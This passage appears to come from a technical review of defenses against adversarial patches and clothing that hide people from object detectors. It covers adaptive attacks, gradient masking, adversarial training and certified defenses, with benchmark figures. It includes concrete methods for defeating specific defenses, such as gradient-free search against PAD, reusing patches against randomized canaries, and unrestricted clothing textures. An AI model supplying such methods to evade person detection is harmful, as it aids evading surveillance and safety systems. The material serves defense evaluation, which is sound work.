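The adaptive patch is weaker than the fixed one against the bare detector, but it's the only one that works against the complete system. The gray square has a lower J than the fixed patch although it hides nobody, so a low J alone doesn't show that an attack succeeded. The average m can also be below 0.5 when one corner scores far above 0.5. A test report should therefore score the final boxes from the whole pipeline.

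Liu and colleagues maximized the error of the final detections, using surrogate gradients for the thresholds in between and no separate loss term for the finder. This is a legitimate adaptive attack, but once the mask covers the patch, the detector receives a black square whatever the pattern looks like. The attacker can then learn only from changes in the mask, and that information has to pass through several approximated steps. Adding a direct penalty on the finder's output avoids most of these approximations.

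SAC lost only 1 point of mAP to this attack on COCO. Liu and colleagues also tried extending the surrogate gradients to the search over tolerances and using a smoother version of a threshold, but neither change beat the simpler attack. They attribute the smoother threshold's failure to an inexact approximation, though such results are also common when an optimizer has poor gradients.

In the SAC paper's breakdown of its defense, most of the robustness to adaptive attack came from training the patch finder on patches optimized to fool it. With a finder trained only on ready-made patches, mAP under adaptive attack was 18.7, barely above the 14.4 of the undefended detector. Also training the finder on optimized patches raised mAP to 40.5, and adding the completion step raised it to 44.0. The optimized training patches came from the same algorithm, with the same number and size of steps, as the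 attack in the final test, so SAC was tested against an attack very similar to the one it had been trained to resist.

Feng's group later expanded its paper and retitled it *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing*. In the new version, the group reports an adaptive attack that breaks existing patch-removal defenses, so a defense that withstood its developers' own attack may still fail against another team's.

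*PatchZero* (2023) describes another trained defense, which marks suspicious pixels and repaints them with the average pixel value. It relies on patches having more texture than natural images, and its developers trained it in two stages to resist adaptive attacks. As with SAC, this training may protect the finder only from attacks similar to those its developers thought of.

The re-test by Zheng and colleagues contradicts SAC's original result, although they say they directly replicated the adaptive attack used by SAC's developers. Liu and colleagues put one patch at a random place in each image, while the benchmark puts a patch on every person. SAC's published patch finder was also trained mostly on one patch size, and SAC was already among the weaker defenses against the benchmark's fixed patches. These differences may explain the contradiction, but a robustness result that doesn't hold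 when another team changes the images and patches is of little use to a buyer, whose images will be different again.

Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard are simpler targets because both find patches with an object detector. Hiding a patch from them is the same kind of problem as hiding a person from the main detector, and the attacker needs one pattern that does both. Gradients pass through both defenses without a surrogate, so Zheng and colleagues only had to add the defense's output to the loss. Neither defense's developers published an adaptive test of it. NAPGuard located fixed patches more accurately than any other defense in the benchmark, but the adaptive attack still weakened it.

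### Reconstruction and diffusion

Some patch defenses for image classifiers find the patch with a saliency map, which shows the parts of the image that most affect the output. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), the paper that introduced NutNet, explains that this works poorly for detectors because, in such maps, a patch that hides an object looks much like the background. NutNet instead cuts the image into blocks and passes them through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder has learned to rebuild only clean scenes, so it reproduces a patch badly, and NutNet masks the blocks with large errors.

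The autoencoder is an ordinary neural network whose gradients are available, so an adaptive attacker can add the reconstruction error of the patch's blocks to the objective and look for a pattern that the autoencoder rebuilds well. According to Zheng and colleagues, NutNet's developers argued that any extra model used to find or filter patches may be open to attack, and the point applies to their own autoencoder. Their adaptive attack affected NutNet more than DIFFender's affected DIFFender. But NutNet started from an average AP 20 points higher against fixed patches, so the comparison doesn't show that DIFFender protects people better against an informed attacker.

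DIFFender uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Guided by two text prompts, it locates the patch and then restores the area underneath. *DisPatch* (2025) describes a newer defense that regenerates the entire image, compares the result with the original, and replaces only the regions that look adversarial. It needs no example patches because it assumes that patches lie outside the range of ordinary images and that a regenerated image will not contain them. The dog patches in the benchmark cast doubt on this assumption, because they show that a pattern can look much more like an ordinary picture and still do some harm.

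*DisPatch* reports strong robustness against adaptive attacks. Its developers ran the tests themselves, as SAC's did, and SAC's record is a reason to treat the result as an upper limit on its robustness until another team has attacked the defense.

Diffusion defenses are difficult to attack for two practical reasons. The gradient has to pass back through many steps of a large network, which takes a lot of memory and time. The output also changes from run to run, so a gradient from one run may point in the wrong direction for the next. Zheng and colleagues attribute DIFFender's better result to this randomness, because it complicates the training of an adaptive patch. That would make an effective patch harder to find, but one may still exist. Athalye and colleagues broke classifier defenses that used randomness in 2018.

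A few checks can show whether randomness or missing gradients account for the result:

- **Averaging:** The testers repeat the attack with more random draws per step. If AP keeps falling as the number of draws increases, the earlier attack was too weak.
- **Fixed randomness:** The testers make the defense use the same random numbers every time. If the attack now succeeds, successful patterns exist for each individual run, and the remaining question is whether one pattern can cover most runs.
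- **Full gradients:** On a small set of images, the testers compute the gradient through every diffusion step instead of approximating it. A large improvement over the approximation is a sign of gradient masking.
- **Surrogate gradients:** The testers treat the regenerated image as identical to the original when they compute the gradient, as attackers do for JPEG compression. This is cheap and should be part of any test.

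The re-test also used a partly rebuilt DIFFender. An attack designed for the original version may be poorly suited to the rebuilt one, which would make the defense look more robust than it is.

### Whether PAD is robust or only hard to optimize against

PAD got the best result in the re-test, but the attack used to test it was one of the least direct. PAD relies on two properties that its developers expect every patch to have, which are content that doesn't belong with the surroundings and a spatial structure that differs from them. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large general-purpose model that outlines regions in an image, then determines the exact area to remove.

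Zheng and colleagues could not trace gradients through SAM, so they required the pattern to resemble its surroundings in content and spatial structure rather than optimizing it against PAD's actual masks. They assumed PAD would then overlook the pattern, but PAD's protection remained largely intact. They explain that SAM's complexity and PAD's use of semantic differences make it difficult to optimize gradients for an adaptive attack.

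That explanation is close to the definition of gradient masking. If PAD resists attack because optimization is difficult, there may be successful patterns that nobody has found yet. The indirect objective makes this more likely, since a pattern can match its surroundings by the testers' measure and still stand out by PAD's. Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in many developers' tests. Requiring a single pattern to blend in with every shirt and background may also have been too strict, because it leaves little freedom to disturb the detector. An attacker who only has to get past PAD might need far less resemblance.

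The re-test did not try to exploit PAD's own mistakes. In photographs of printed patches, Zheng and colleagues noticed that PAD tends to mistake people for patches and remove them. A hiding attack succeeds if the person is missing from the output, whichever component is responsible, so an attacker could look for a pattern that makes PAD blank out the wearer. Such a pattern should stand out from its surroundings, the opposite of what the testers required.

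Some evidence favors PAD. It did well on AdvCloak and the dog patches without any training on patches. The two properties it relies on are broad, and a pattern that hides a person while appearing to belong on that person may be rare. But AdvCloak and the dog patches are fixed patterns made without regard to PAD. The results show that PAD generalizes well to such patterns, but they don't settle what a deliberate search would find.

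That search is feasible. SAM is a neural network, so gradients pass through much of it and probably stop at discrete steps, such as choosing which regions to remove. Testers could replace those steps with smooth approximations, as Liu and colleagues did for SAC's thresholds. They could also train a small network to imitate PAD's masks, optimize the pattern against the imitation, and then test it on the real defense.

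In a gradient-free search, the tester changes the pattern slightly, runs PAD and the detector, keeps the change if the detector becomes less confident that a person is present, and repeats. This is slow because PAD takes about 30 seconds per image. A search with 10,000 trial patterns, each scored on 100 images, takes 30 million seconds, or nearly a year, on one processor and three and a half days on 100 processors. That is a lot of computation for a university group comparing nine defenses, but very little for a state that wants to defeat one. PAD's slowness therefore protects it better in academic tests than it would in a war, and a faster version built for live video would take proportionally less computation to attack.

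Whichever search the testers choose, they also need to show that it works. They can enlarge the pattern until it covers the entire person, at which point almost any competent attack should succeed. If AP stays high even then, the fault probably lies with the attack. They should also record PAD's mask for every failed pattern and score the same pattern with PAD switched off:

| PAD's mask | Detector with PAD switched off | Likely reason for the failure |
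|---|---|---|
| Covers the pattern | Misses the person | The search has not learned to evade PAD |
| Leaves the pattern visible | Finds the person | Evading PAD has cost the pattern its effect |
| Covers the pattern | Finds the person | The search has achieved neither goal |

Only the result in the middle row supports the claim that PAD forces a real trade-off, and only if it recurs across several kinds of search. A failure of the first or third kind is better evidence about the optimizer than about PAD. If gradient-free search beats the gradient-based attack, or if patterns made to evade NutNet work better on PAD than patterns made for PAD itself, gradient masking is the likely explanation. One pattern that reliably hides people from the detector with PAD running would settle the question. If the testers find none, the report should state how many patterns, restarts and processor-hours they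 used, because the result holds only for an attacker who can make about the same effort.

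## Adaptive attacks on retrained and internally filtered detectors

Some defenses leave the patch in the image and try to make the detector work despite it. They do this by retraining the detector on attacked images, limiting the strength of its internal signals, or adding a protective pattern. Gradients still pass through most of these systems, so an attacker can run an ordinary patch attack on the altered detector without a surrogate. A failed attack is therefore less likely to result from gradient masking than it was with PAD or DIFFender, but the attack may still have been too weak or the patch too small.

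### Adversarial training

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. An inner attack looks for the change to the image that most increases the current model's error, and an outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked image. The developer is looking for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + M · δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its correct boxes, L the detector's error and δ the change to the pixels. The mask M is 1 where the attacker may change the image and 0 elsewhere. Because the inner attack always uses the model's current weights, the model can't succeed by memorizing a fixed set of patches.

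In the most studied version, M is 1 everywhere and δ changes each pixel by at most 4/255, less than 2% of the brightness range. This noise leaves people easy to recognize, but an attacker could only add it by tampering with the camera's output. A printed patch changes a small area as strongly as the ink allows, so training a detector on faint noise gives it no examples of such changes.

Training on patches with a ten-step inner attack takes roughly eleven times as much compute as ordinary training, because every training step needs ten extra forward and backward passes. Trying several positions for the patch, as earlier methods for classifiers did, adds more compute, and a detector's training image may contain many objects that each need a patch.

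*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed to position patches and to optimize them during training. It gives each training object a 50% chance of receiving a square patch at a random position, since a fixed position would reveal where the box should be. It divides the square into 64 tiles and keeps the half with the largest gradients, so one backward pass replaces the search for a good position. It then adds faint noise to the whole image. PBCAT uses an existing method called FreeAT, which computes the gradients for the weights and the pixels in the same backward pass and updates both at once. It uses each batch of images eight times, and the attack improves with each repetition. Li and colleagues report that the total computation is comparable to that of ordinary training.

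The table gives person AP for Faster R-CNN, with each attack optimized against the model being tested. The board is the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues. The two clothing patterns are the repeating texture and the camouflage by Hu's group, both rendered on a 3D human figure.

| Training | Board | Repeating texture | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
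| Whole-image noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT cost less than 1 point of AP on clean images. Surprisingly, training on square patches alone didn't help at all, while faint noise helped against every attack. Adding square patches to the noise improved the result for the board but made both clothing results worse, and only the selection of tiles reversed that. The choice of tiles matters too, because with randomly selected tiles AP against the repeating texture was just 14.2. (The paper gives 63.3 instead of 60.2 for PBCAT in its breakdown of components, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect these comparisons.)

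Training on larger patches doesn't work either. When Li and colleagues doubled the width of the training patch, AP fell from 78.3 to 63.4 against the board and from 50.8 to 24.6 against the repeating texture. They suspect that a large, strong patch destroys so much of the person's appearance that the model has little left to learn from.

The gains vary a lot between detectors. On FCOS, a single-stage detector, PBCAT scored 58.0 against the board. The paper presents this as 28 points better than noise training, but FCOS with ordinary training scored 53.9, so the gain over no defense was only about 4 points. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT scored 56.8 against the camouflage but 16.8 against the repeating texture. The study includes no YOLO detectors, so buyers whose cameras or drones use one can't rely on these figures.

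Both clothing attacks also restrict the pattern, which must repeat in one and resemble ordinary camouflage in the other. Zhang and colleagues dropped these restrictions and optimized every pixel of the rendered clothes. A noise-trained Faster R-CNN had an AP of 62.65 against clothes made for the undefended detector, but only 5.97 against clothes made for the noise-trained one. With noise training, AP was 30.5 and 39.6 against the restricted patterns, so the unrestricted attack is much stronger. They didn't test PBCAT, but its AP would probably also be well below 60 against such clothes.

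### Successive rounds of patches and training

A developer who retrains a detector should expect attackers to make a new patch for the new weights. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) simulated this exchange on YOLOv10 in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. They optimized a patch against the ordinary detector, retrained the detector with it, optimized a new patch against the retrained detector, and continued this way through five rounds of training. They made either one or three patches per round and trained on either the latest patches or all patches so far. They tested the detectors on four further patches per round that were not used in training.

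Their AP is an average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it is lower than the other scores in this section. The ordinary detector scored 59 on clean images and 52 with plain gray squares on some of the people. The gray squares are a control that separates the effect of covering part of a person from the effect of the pattern. In the simplest set-up, with one patch per round and no reuse of old ones, the patches lowered AP by a further 10 points on average and 16 at most.

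With three patches per round, the retrained detectors resisted new patches better but tended to lose some of their resistance to patches from the previous round. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set prevented this. Detectors from later rounds did better on average in every set-up, but each new round of patches still lowered the detectors' AP more than gray squares did. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough.

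Retraining may even help the attacker find better patterns. When the training set kept all earlier patches, patches from later rounds tended to do more damage to 21 ordinary YOLO detectors that were not used in the attacks or the retraining, though the trend was uneven. Making one patch took about 3.5 hours on a single consumer graphics card, so an attacker can easily run another round.

This study doesn't directly test methods like PBCAT, because its patches stayed fixed while the detector trained for 100 epochs, whereas PBCAT's inner attack changes as the detector's weights change. The training and test patches also differed in size, which may explain some of the remaining loss. The result applies most directly to developers who collect patches, retrain once and test with the same collection.

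### Limiting the detector's internal signals

At each position in an image, a convolutional detector computes a list of numbers, called a feature vector, that describes what is there. Patches tend to increase the length of these vectors, and Feature Norm Clip limits it. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the limit is 5, for example, the vector (6, 8), which has a length of 10, is shortened to (3, 4), which has the same direction. The detector needs no retraining.

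Zhang and colleagues chose Feature Norm Clip for their patch-size experiment because it makes no assumption about patch size. At the standard size, the defended Faster R-CNN stayed above 53 AP against every patch they tried, including an adaptive one optimized on the defended model, while the undefended detector scored 37.30. As the patches grew, the defended detector's AP stayed above 60 against patches made for the undefended detector, so testing with those alone would have made the defense look robust at every size. Its AP against adaptive patches dropped quickly, and at 1.5 times the standard width it did no better than the undefended detector.

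On a person whose box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, even the larger patch covers only 22.5% of the box, compared with 10% for the standard patch. All the patterns had the same resolution, so the attacker gained no extra pixels to optimize. A likelier explanation is that the filter limits the signal at each position but not the number of positions, and a patch 1.5 times as wide covers 2.25 times as many. Clothing covers even more, and an adaptive clothing texture reduced AP to 0.91.

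### Spectral decomposition

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combine an image filter with a noise-trained detector. The filter uses a wavelet transform, which measures contrast separately at fine and coarse scales. For a block of four gray values, with a and b above c and d, it computes three differences:

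(b + d − a − c)/2, (c + d − a − b)/2 and (a + d − b − c)/2

The filter combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and marks an area for blurring if the result, averaged with its neighbors, exceeds 0.17. On a scale from 0 to 1, it blurs stripes of 0.3 and 0.7, which give 0.4, but not stripes of 0.45 and 0.55, which give 0.1. It then repeats the calculation on averages of the blocks to find coarser patterns.

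The detector runs on the original image and on three versions filtered to different depths, and the system merges all the boxes. A hiding attack has to succeed in all four versions, but an appearing attack may need to succeed in only one. Running the detector four times reduces the speed from about 44 images a second to 18 on the graphics card used in the paper.

The developers tried three white-box attacks with the board patch. The first, a direct attack, optimized the pattern through the filter and the detector. The second added a penalty on contrast to leave less for the filter to blur, and the third allowed only pixel values close to mid-gray.

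| Attack | AP, filter with ordinary detector | AP, filter with noise-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.68 | 90.04 |
| Contrast penalty | 71.85 | 88.00 |
| Mid-gray values only | 58.78 | 92.71 |

The low-contrast pattern was the most effective against the ordinary detector and the least effective against the noise-trained one. This fits the developers' reasoning that an attacker who evades the filter is left with a weak pattern, which noise training can handle. The combination also did better than either part alone against larger patterns:

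| Defense | T-shirt patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.93 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Noise training | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| Filter | 60.16 | 15.86 | 4.71 |
| Both | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

The mathematical argument behind the combination is weaker than these results. Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that faint noise always produces low contrast in the wavelet transform. They then conclude that a low-contrast pattern must be faint, which doesn't follow. Changing a plain shirt from black to white alters every pixel by the maximum amount but creates contrast only at the edges. The filter also converts the image to gray before measuring anything, so it can't detect a pattern whose colors differ but are equally bright. The mid-gray attack excludes such patterns because it restricts color as well as brightness. The attack with a contrast penalty could in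 principle produce one, but the paper reports results for only one weighting of the penalty. No one knows yet whether a colorful pattern of even brightness would fool a noise-trained detector, and a second team should test this first.

Results on YOLOv8 were weaker. The developers had to replace the main part of the network to train it on noise, and the resulting model's AP on clean photographs was about 66, compared with 96 for Faster R-CNN. Against the camouflage clothing, the full defense scored 53.07, lower than the 60.42 for noise training combined with Local Gradient Smoothing.

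### Protective patterns added to the image

A second pattern might restore a detection that a printed patch suppresses. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame*, surround every image with the same optimized border, 80 pixels wide, and leave the detector unchanged. Training alternates between updating a patch to minimize the detector's objectness scores and updating the border to minimize the difference between the detector's outputs for the attacked and clean images.

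Yu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack by optimizing new board patches with the finished border in place. On YOLOv2, AP fell from 51.96 with the fixed patch to 44.49 with the adaptive one, compared with 18.80 for the undefended detector. On Faster R-CNN, it fell from 69.32 to 59.41, compared with 49.21 undefended. They argue mathematically that an adaptive patch resembles the patches the border was trained against, so it should gain little. In a separate test with patches 1.5 times as large, the border raised AP from 10.82 to 44.72, but the paper doesn't describe those patches as adaptive.

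*Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds small patterns near places where a person may be hidden. An attack that hides a person usually leaves boxes whose scores are too low to report. The defense places a pattern next to such boxes if they score above 0.05, then runs the detector again. One pattern, the canary, is a picture of an animal such as a zebra, optimized so that the detector finds it in normal scenes but misses it near an adversarial patch. If the detector misses the canary, the defense raises an alarm. The other pattern, the woodpecker, counteracts the patch, and the defense raises an alarm if a new person appears in the output.

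The developers attacked both kinds on YOLOv8, making a separate patch for each of 488 images. The attack succeeded on 338 images (69%) against a single canary in a fixed position and on 228 (47%) against a single fixed woodpecker. They then randomized the defense, using one of three canaries in one of two positions, or a woodpecker in one of two positions. No patch succeeded against either randomized version, after about 900 hours of computation on the canaries and 430 on the woodpeckers.

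The result of zero successes against the woodpecker probably understates what an attacker could achieve. The attacker could have reused the 228 patches made for the woodpecker on the left, which should still work whenever the defense chooses that side. This would give about 114 successes in a single run. Either a patch had to work against both positions to count as a success, or the new search missed patterns that the attacker already had. In the first case, the result doesn't rule out patches that escape detection half the time.

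Randomization still helps on video because the defense makes a new choice for every frame. A patch that escapes half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping ten frames in a row. False alarms also add up across frames. Feng, Li and colleagues found suspicious low-scoring boxes around unattacked objects in 15.5% of images. These boxes led to false alarms in 4.9% of cases for the canary and 1.4% for the woodpecker. If these rates are shares of all images, a system that checks ten images a second would raise a false canary alarm about every two seconds.

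An attacker could also push the low-scoring boxes below 0.05, leaving the defense nowhere to put its patterns. In 40 test images, this required patches about as large as the person on average, instead of about a fifth of that size. The developers consider such patches impractical, which is reasonable for a board, but adversarial clothing already covers most of a person.

### Attacks by other teams

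The defensive frame did much worse when other teams attacked it. Feng, Li and colleagues defeated it in 357 of their 488 images (73%). Li and colleagues measured an AP of 19.3 on Faster R-CNN, lower than the 37.3 without any defense. Their version of the frame also reduced AP on clean images to 69.1, compared with 89.0 in the original paper, so they may not have reproduced it well. But the two teams reached the same conclusion with different detectors. The border never changes, so an attacker can treat it as a fixed part of the image, and the mathematical argument for its robustness evidently doesn't hold in practice.

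Feature Norm Clip kept part of its advantage under adaptive attack. In addition to the patch-size experiment, Yu and colleagues tested it against adaptive patches to compare it with their own method. It raised AP from 49.21 to 55.31 on Faster R-CNN and from 18.80 to 38.59 on YOLOv2. Among these defenses, only Feature Norm Clip still improved AP when people other than its developers attacked it, and only for patches of roughly the standard size.

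The results for PBCAT, the spectral defense and the randomized patterns all come from their own developers. PBCAT and the spectral defense also share several authors with the study of unrestricted clothing, so the three papers are not independent checks on one another. The unrestricted clothing broke a noise-trained detector from the same group, but neither defense paper uses that attack, and the 2026 paper says that no unconstrained texture attack exists. Another team could use the clothing attack, with the same rendering method, to check both defenses' scores of 55 to 70 against clothing.

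## Proofs that no patch of a given size can hide an object

Test results for empirical defenses depend on how hard someone searched for a pattern that beats them. Certified defenses use a certificate instead, which is a proof that the system will still detect a particular object in a particular image whatever an attacker prints, as long as the patches stay within stated limits on number, size, shape and position. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the model and the defense. Gradient masking can't inflate certified results, because the proof covers every possible pattern, including those that no optimizer would find.

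Certified recall is the share of labeled objects in a test set for which the proof succeeds. If a test set contains 200 people and the proof succeeds for 36 of them, certified recall is 18%. The other 164 are not necessarily vulnerable, since a failed proof doesn't show that a working patch exists. Computing a certificate requires the object's true box, so developers can only do it on labeled test images. Operators of a deployed system run the same defense but can't determine which people in view are protected.

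### DetectorGuard

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a classifier built to resist patches. The classifier scans the image window by window and marks places that seem to contain an object. If it marks a cluster where the detector has no box, the system raises an alert, so a hiding attack has to defeat both models.

The classifier resists patches because each of its features depends on a region of only 33 by 33 pixels. In a 416 by 416 image, it computes a grid of 48 by 48 features, spaced about 8 pixels apart. A patch p pixels wide can affect at most

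⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction, where r is the width of the region, s is the spacing, and the brackets mean rounding up. A 32-pixel patch affects (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 features in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 in the grid. The classifier also replaces negative evidence with zero, so the attacker can cancel the evidence from those 64 features but can't make them outweigh the rest. For each patch position, the proof sets the affected features to zero and checks whether the others still produce a cluster large enough for an alert.

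Classifiers of this type are not very accurate, but the design tolerates many of their mistakes. When the detector predicts a box and the classifier marks nothing, the system accepts the box. *DetectorGuard* reports a loss of less than 1 point of AP on clean images. However, certified recall is low because the proof can't succeed for an object that the classifier misses. The proof succeeds most often for large objects. In VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, it succeeds for about 60% of dogs when the patch is near the dog but not on it.

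An alert counts as a success in the proof, but some alerts are false. With YOLOv4, false alerts occurred on 4.0% of clean VOC images and 1.6% of clean COCO images. If the COCO rate held for video, a camera recording 30 frames a second would trigger about 29 false alerts a minute.

### ObjectSeeker's argument

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) uses neither the special classifier nor the alerts. The defense draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and blacks out each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 masked images. It runs an ordinary detector on these and on the original image. To remove redundant boxes, it discards a box from a masked image if a box from the original covers more than 60% of it, then merges the remaining boxes that largely coincide.

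The proof that an object will be detected has these steps:

1. The attacker controls one patch of a stated size and shape. All pixels outside the patch stay as they were.
2. At least one line misses the patch, so blacking out the side that contains the patch removes it completely. The resulting image is the same whatever the attacker printed.
3. On at least one of these patch-free images, the detector outputs a box of the right class that lies sufficiently on the object. The test team checks this by running the detector.
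4. The attacker can't prevent this box from appearing. The attacker may still control the boxes from the original image and from any masked image in which the patch is visible, and could use them to get the good box discarded.
5. The defense discards the good box only if a box from the original image covers more than 60% of it. That other box must then cover part of the object too. If the good box has area B, of which S lies outside the object, and the object has area G, the other box covers more than (0.6B − S)/G of the object.
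6. Merging boxes can only increase the area they cover. If (0.6B − S)/G exceeds a chosen threshold T, the final output therefore contains a box that covers more than T of the object.

The team repeats steps 2 to 6 for every position the patch could take and counts the object as certified only if the proof succeeds for all of them. With T set to zero, the last step requires that less than 60% of the good box lies outside the object. Certification therefore depends mainly on whether the detector can recognize the object from the part that remains visible, which varies from object to object.

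### An example with a person and a 1% patch

The standard test uses a square patch covering 1% of the image. In an image of 416 by 416 pixels, this is about 42 by 42 pixels. Suppose a person's box is 120 pixels wide and 300 tall, about 21% of the image, and extends from column 140 to 260 and from row 60 to 360. The patch is in the middle of the box, from column 179 to 221 and row 189 to 231. The lines are 14 pixels apart. These are the four masks that remove the patch while leaving as much of the person as possible:

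| Area blacked out | What remains of the person | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Above row 238 | Legs, 41% of the box | 24% |
| Below row 182 | Head and chest, 41% | 24% |
| Left of column 224 | A strip on the right, 30% | 18% |
| Right of column 168 | A strip on the left, 23% | 14% |

The last column assumes that the detector draws its box exactly around the visible part, so the guarantee is 0.6 times that part. Only one of the masks has to work, so if the detector recognizes a person from the head and chest alone, no pattern in this position can hide the person completely. A patch over the feet would be easier to defend against, because blacking out everything below row 308 leaves 83% of the box.

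A patch of this size can touch the person's box in 54,901 positions, and the certificate requires the check to pass at every one. This is feasible because all the checks use the same 120 masked images, which the detector has to process only once.

### Certified recall by patch position

Xiang and colleagues compared the two defenses on the same detector, YOLOR, with a 1% square patch and T set to zero. They set the confidence threshold so that, without a patch, the detector found 80% of objects on VOC and on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, and 60% on COCO. A patch is "far" if more than 10% of the image's width and height separates it from the object, and "on the object" if any of it lies inside the object's box. The table gives certified recall in percent, ignoring class labels because DetectorGuard can't guarantee them.

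| Patch position | VOC, DetectorGuard | VOC, ObjectSeeker | COCO, DetectorGuard | COCO, ObjectSeeker | KITTI, DetectorGuard | KITTI, ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 32.7 | 61.9 | 13.7 | 44.6 | 24.2 | 82.6 |
| Close | 25.1 | 49.8 | 8.0 | 31.8 | 8.3 | 49.0 |
| On the object | 12.0 | 21.5 | 3.0 | 18.1 | 0.7 | 10.3 |

ObjectSeeker is much better in every case, and it lowers AP on clean images by about 1 point. It's most useful against a patch placed away from the object. People who want to hide usually wear or carry the patch, so the bottom row applies to them, where the guarantee covers between a tenth and a fifth of objects. Also requiring the correct class label reduces the VOC figure from 21.5 to 18.0.

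A threshold of zero is lenient because a box that touches any part of the object counts as a detection. When Xiang and colleagues averaged certified recall over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it fell from 18.0 to 4.35 for patches on VOC objects. They suggest that zero may be good enough for counting objects, but that a robot steering around obstacles needs a higher threshold. A system that aims a camera or a weapon would also need a higher one.

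The criterion also sets no limit on the size of the output box. Xiang and colleagues point out that a defense could satisfy it by answering every suspected attack with image-sized boxes for all classes, which would be useless to an operator. They built a variant that guarantees an IoU above 0.5, the usual standard for a correct detection. It certifies 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects, but only against far patches.

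ObjectSeeker also needs a lot of computation, because it runs the detector 121 times per image. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 images a second on eight graphics cards by using ten lines in each direction instead of 30 and halving the image resolution. Eight cards may be acceptable at a fixed site, but a small drone could not carry them. DetectorGuard needs much less computation, taking about twice as long as an undefended detector on one card and hardly any longer on two.

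Both certificates cover only hiding attacks. ObjectSeeker may make appearing attacks easier, because it keeps confident boxes from any masked image, so a patch designed to be detected as a person would need to succeed in only one of them.

### Limits on size, shape and number

Xiang and colleagues raised the patch size from 1% to 10% of the image without changing the defense. Certified recall fell gradually for patches on the object but barely changed for patches elsewhere. Patch shape also made little difference, as certified recall on VOC objects stayed between 16.8% and 21.3% for rectangles covering 1% of the image with width-to-height ratios from 16:1 to 1:16. A certificate for a rectangle also applies to any shape that fits inside it.

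Stating the limit as a percentage of the image can mislead, because a real patch has a fixed physical size. If the person in the example is 1.75 m tall, a 1% patch is about 25 cm square. The board Thys and colleagues made in 2019, about 40 cm square, would cover 2.7% of the image, so the standard certificate doesn't apply to it at this range. At three times the distance, the person is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. The board now covers 0.3% of the image, which is within the limit, but the proof still has to allow for a 42-pixel patch, which is wider than the person. The certificate may fail even though the real board would leave most of the person visible.

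Xiang and colleagues found that 9.7% of VOC objects and 47.2% of COCO objects are smaller than the 1% patch, which can cover many of them completely. A buyer should therefore ask for certified recall at a stated physical patch size and range. The supplier can compute this without modifying ObjectSeeker, because only the proof uses the patch size.

Two patches are much harder to handle than one. If they are on opposite sides of a person, a single mask that removes both may remove the person too. The defense must then try pairs of masks, and 120 masks form 7,140 pairs and 280,840 triples. Xiang and colleagues tested two patches of 0.5% each on 200 VOC images, using a smaller set of 40 masks. They estimated certified recall at 51.7% for patches far from the object and 5.1% for patches on it. These figures are not true certified recall because the team checked only one in 2,500 of the possible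 pairs of positions.

### Why the proof can't cover camouflage

Suppose the person in the example wears a patterned shirt that spans the full width of the box from row 110 to row 230 and covers about 8% of the image. Blacking out everything above row 238 removes the shirt and leaves the legs, so a certificate is still possible if the detector can recognize a person from the legs alone. If the trousers are patterned as well, the only useful mask leaves the part of the head above row 98, which is 13% of the box. If the pattern covers the head too, any mask that removes it leaves the detector no clean pixels of the person, and step 3 of the proof fails.

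Changing the masks would not help, because both defenses allow the attacker to give the pixels inside the patch any values. A patch covering the whole person could show an exact picture of the wall behind them, and nothing in the image would indicate that a person is there. Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that cover the whole object because not even a human could detect a completely invisible object.

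Real camouflage is far less powerful. A human can easily see a person in patterned clothes, and cloth can't match the background from every angle. A useful certificate for clothing or vehicle paint would therefore have to restrict what the pattern can look like, for example by describing how cloth folds and catches the light. Neither defense does this. Their threat model also gives the attacker too much freedom by allowing colors that no printer can produce. But it assumes that the patch leaves the rest of the image unchanged, which may not be true if a large bright panel makes the camera adjust its exposure.

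### Average precision under attack and certified recall

Zheng and colleagues included DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker in their benchmark, in a separate test with one, two or three T-SEA patches. They report person AP in a table, but give no results for the certified defenses with three patches.

| Defense | YOLOv3, 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | Faster R-CNN, 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
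| None | 32.20 | 29.83 | 27.14 | 43.67 | 41.04 | 36.52 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 68.91 | – | 71.45 | 71.03 | – |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 68.32 | – | 70.63 | 70.04 | – |
| SAC | 61.92 | 58.51 | 57.33 | 67.35 | 65.62 | 61.39 |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.23 | 83.10 | 85.92 | 84.14 | 81.35 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 82.09 | 86.12 | 83.57 | 81.42 |

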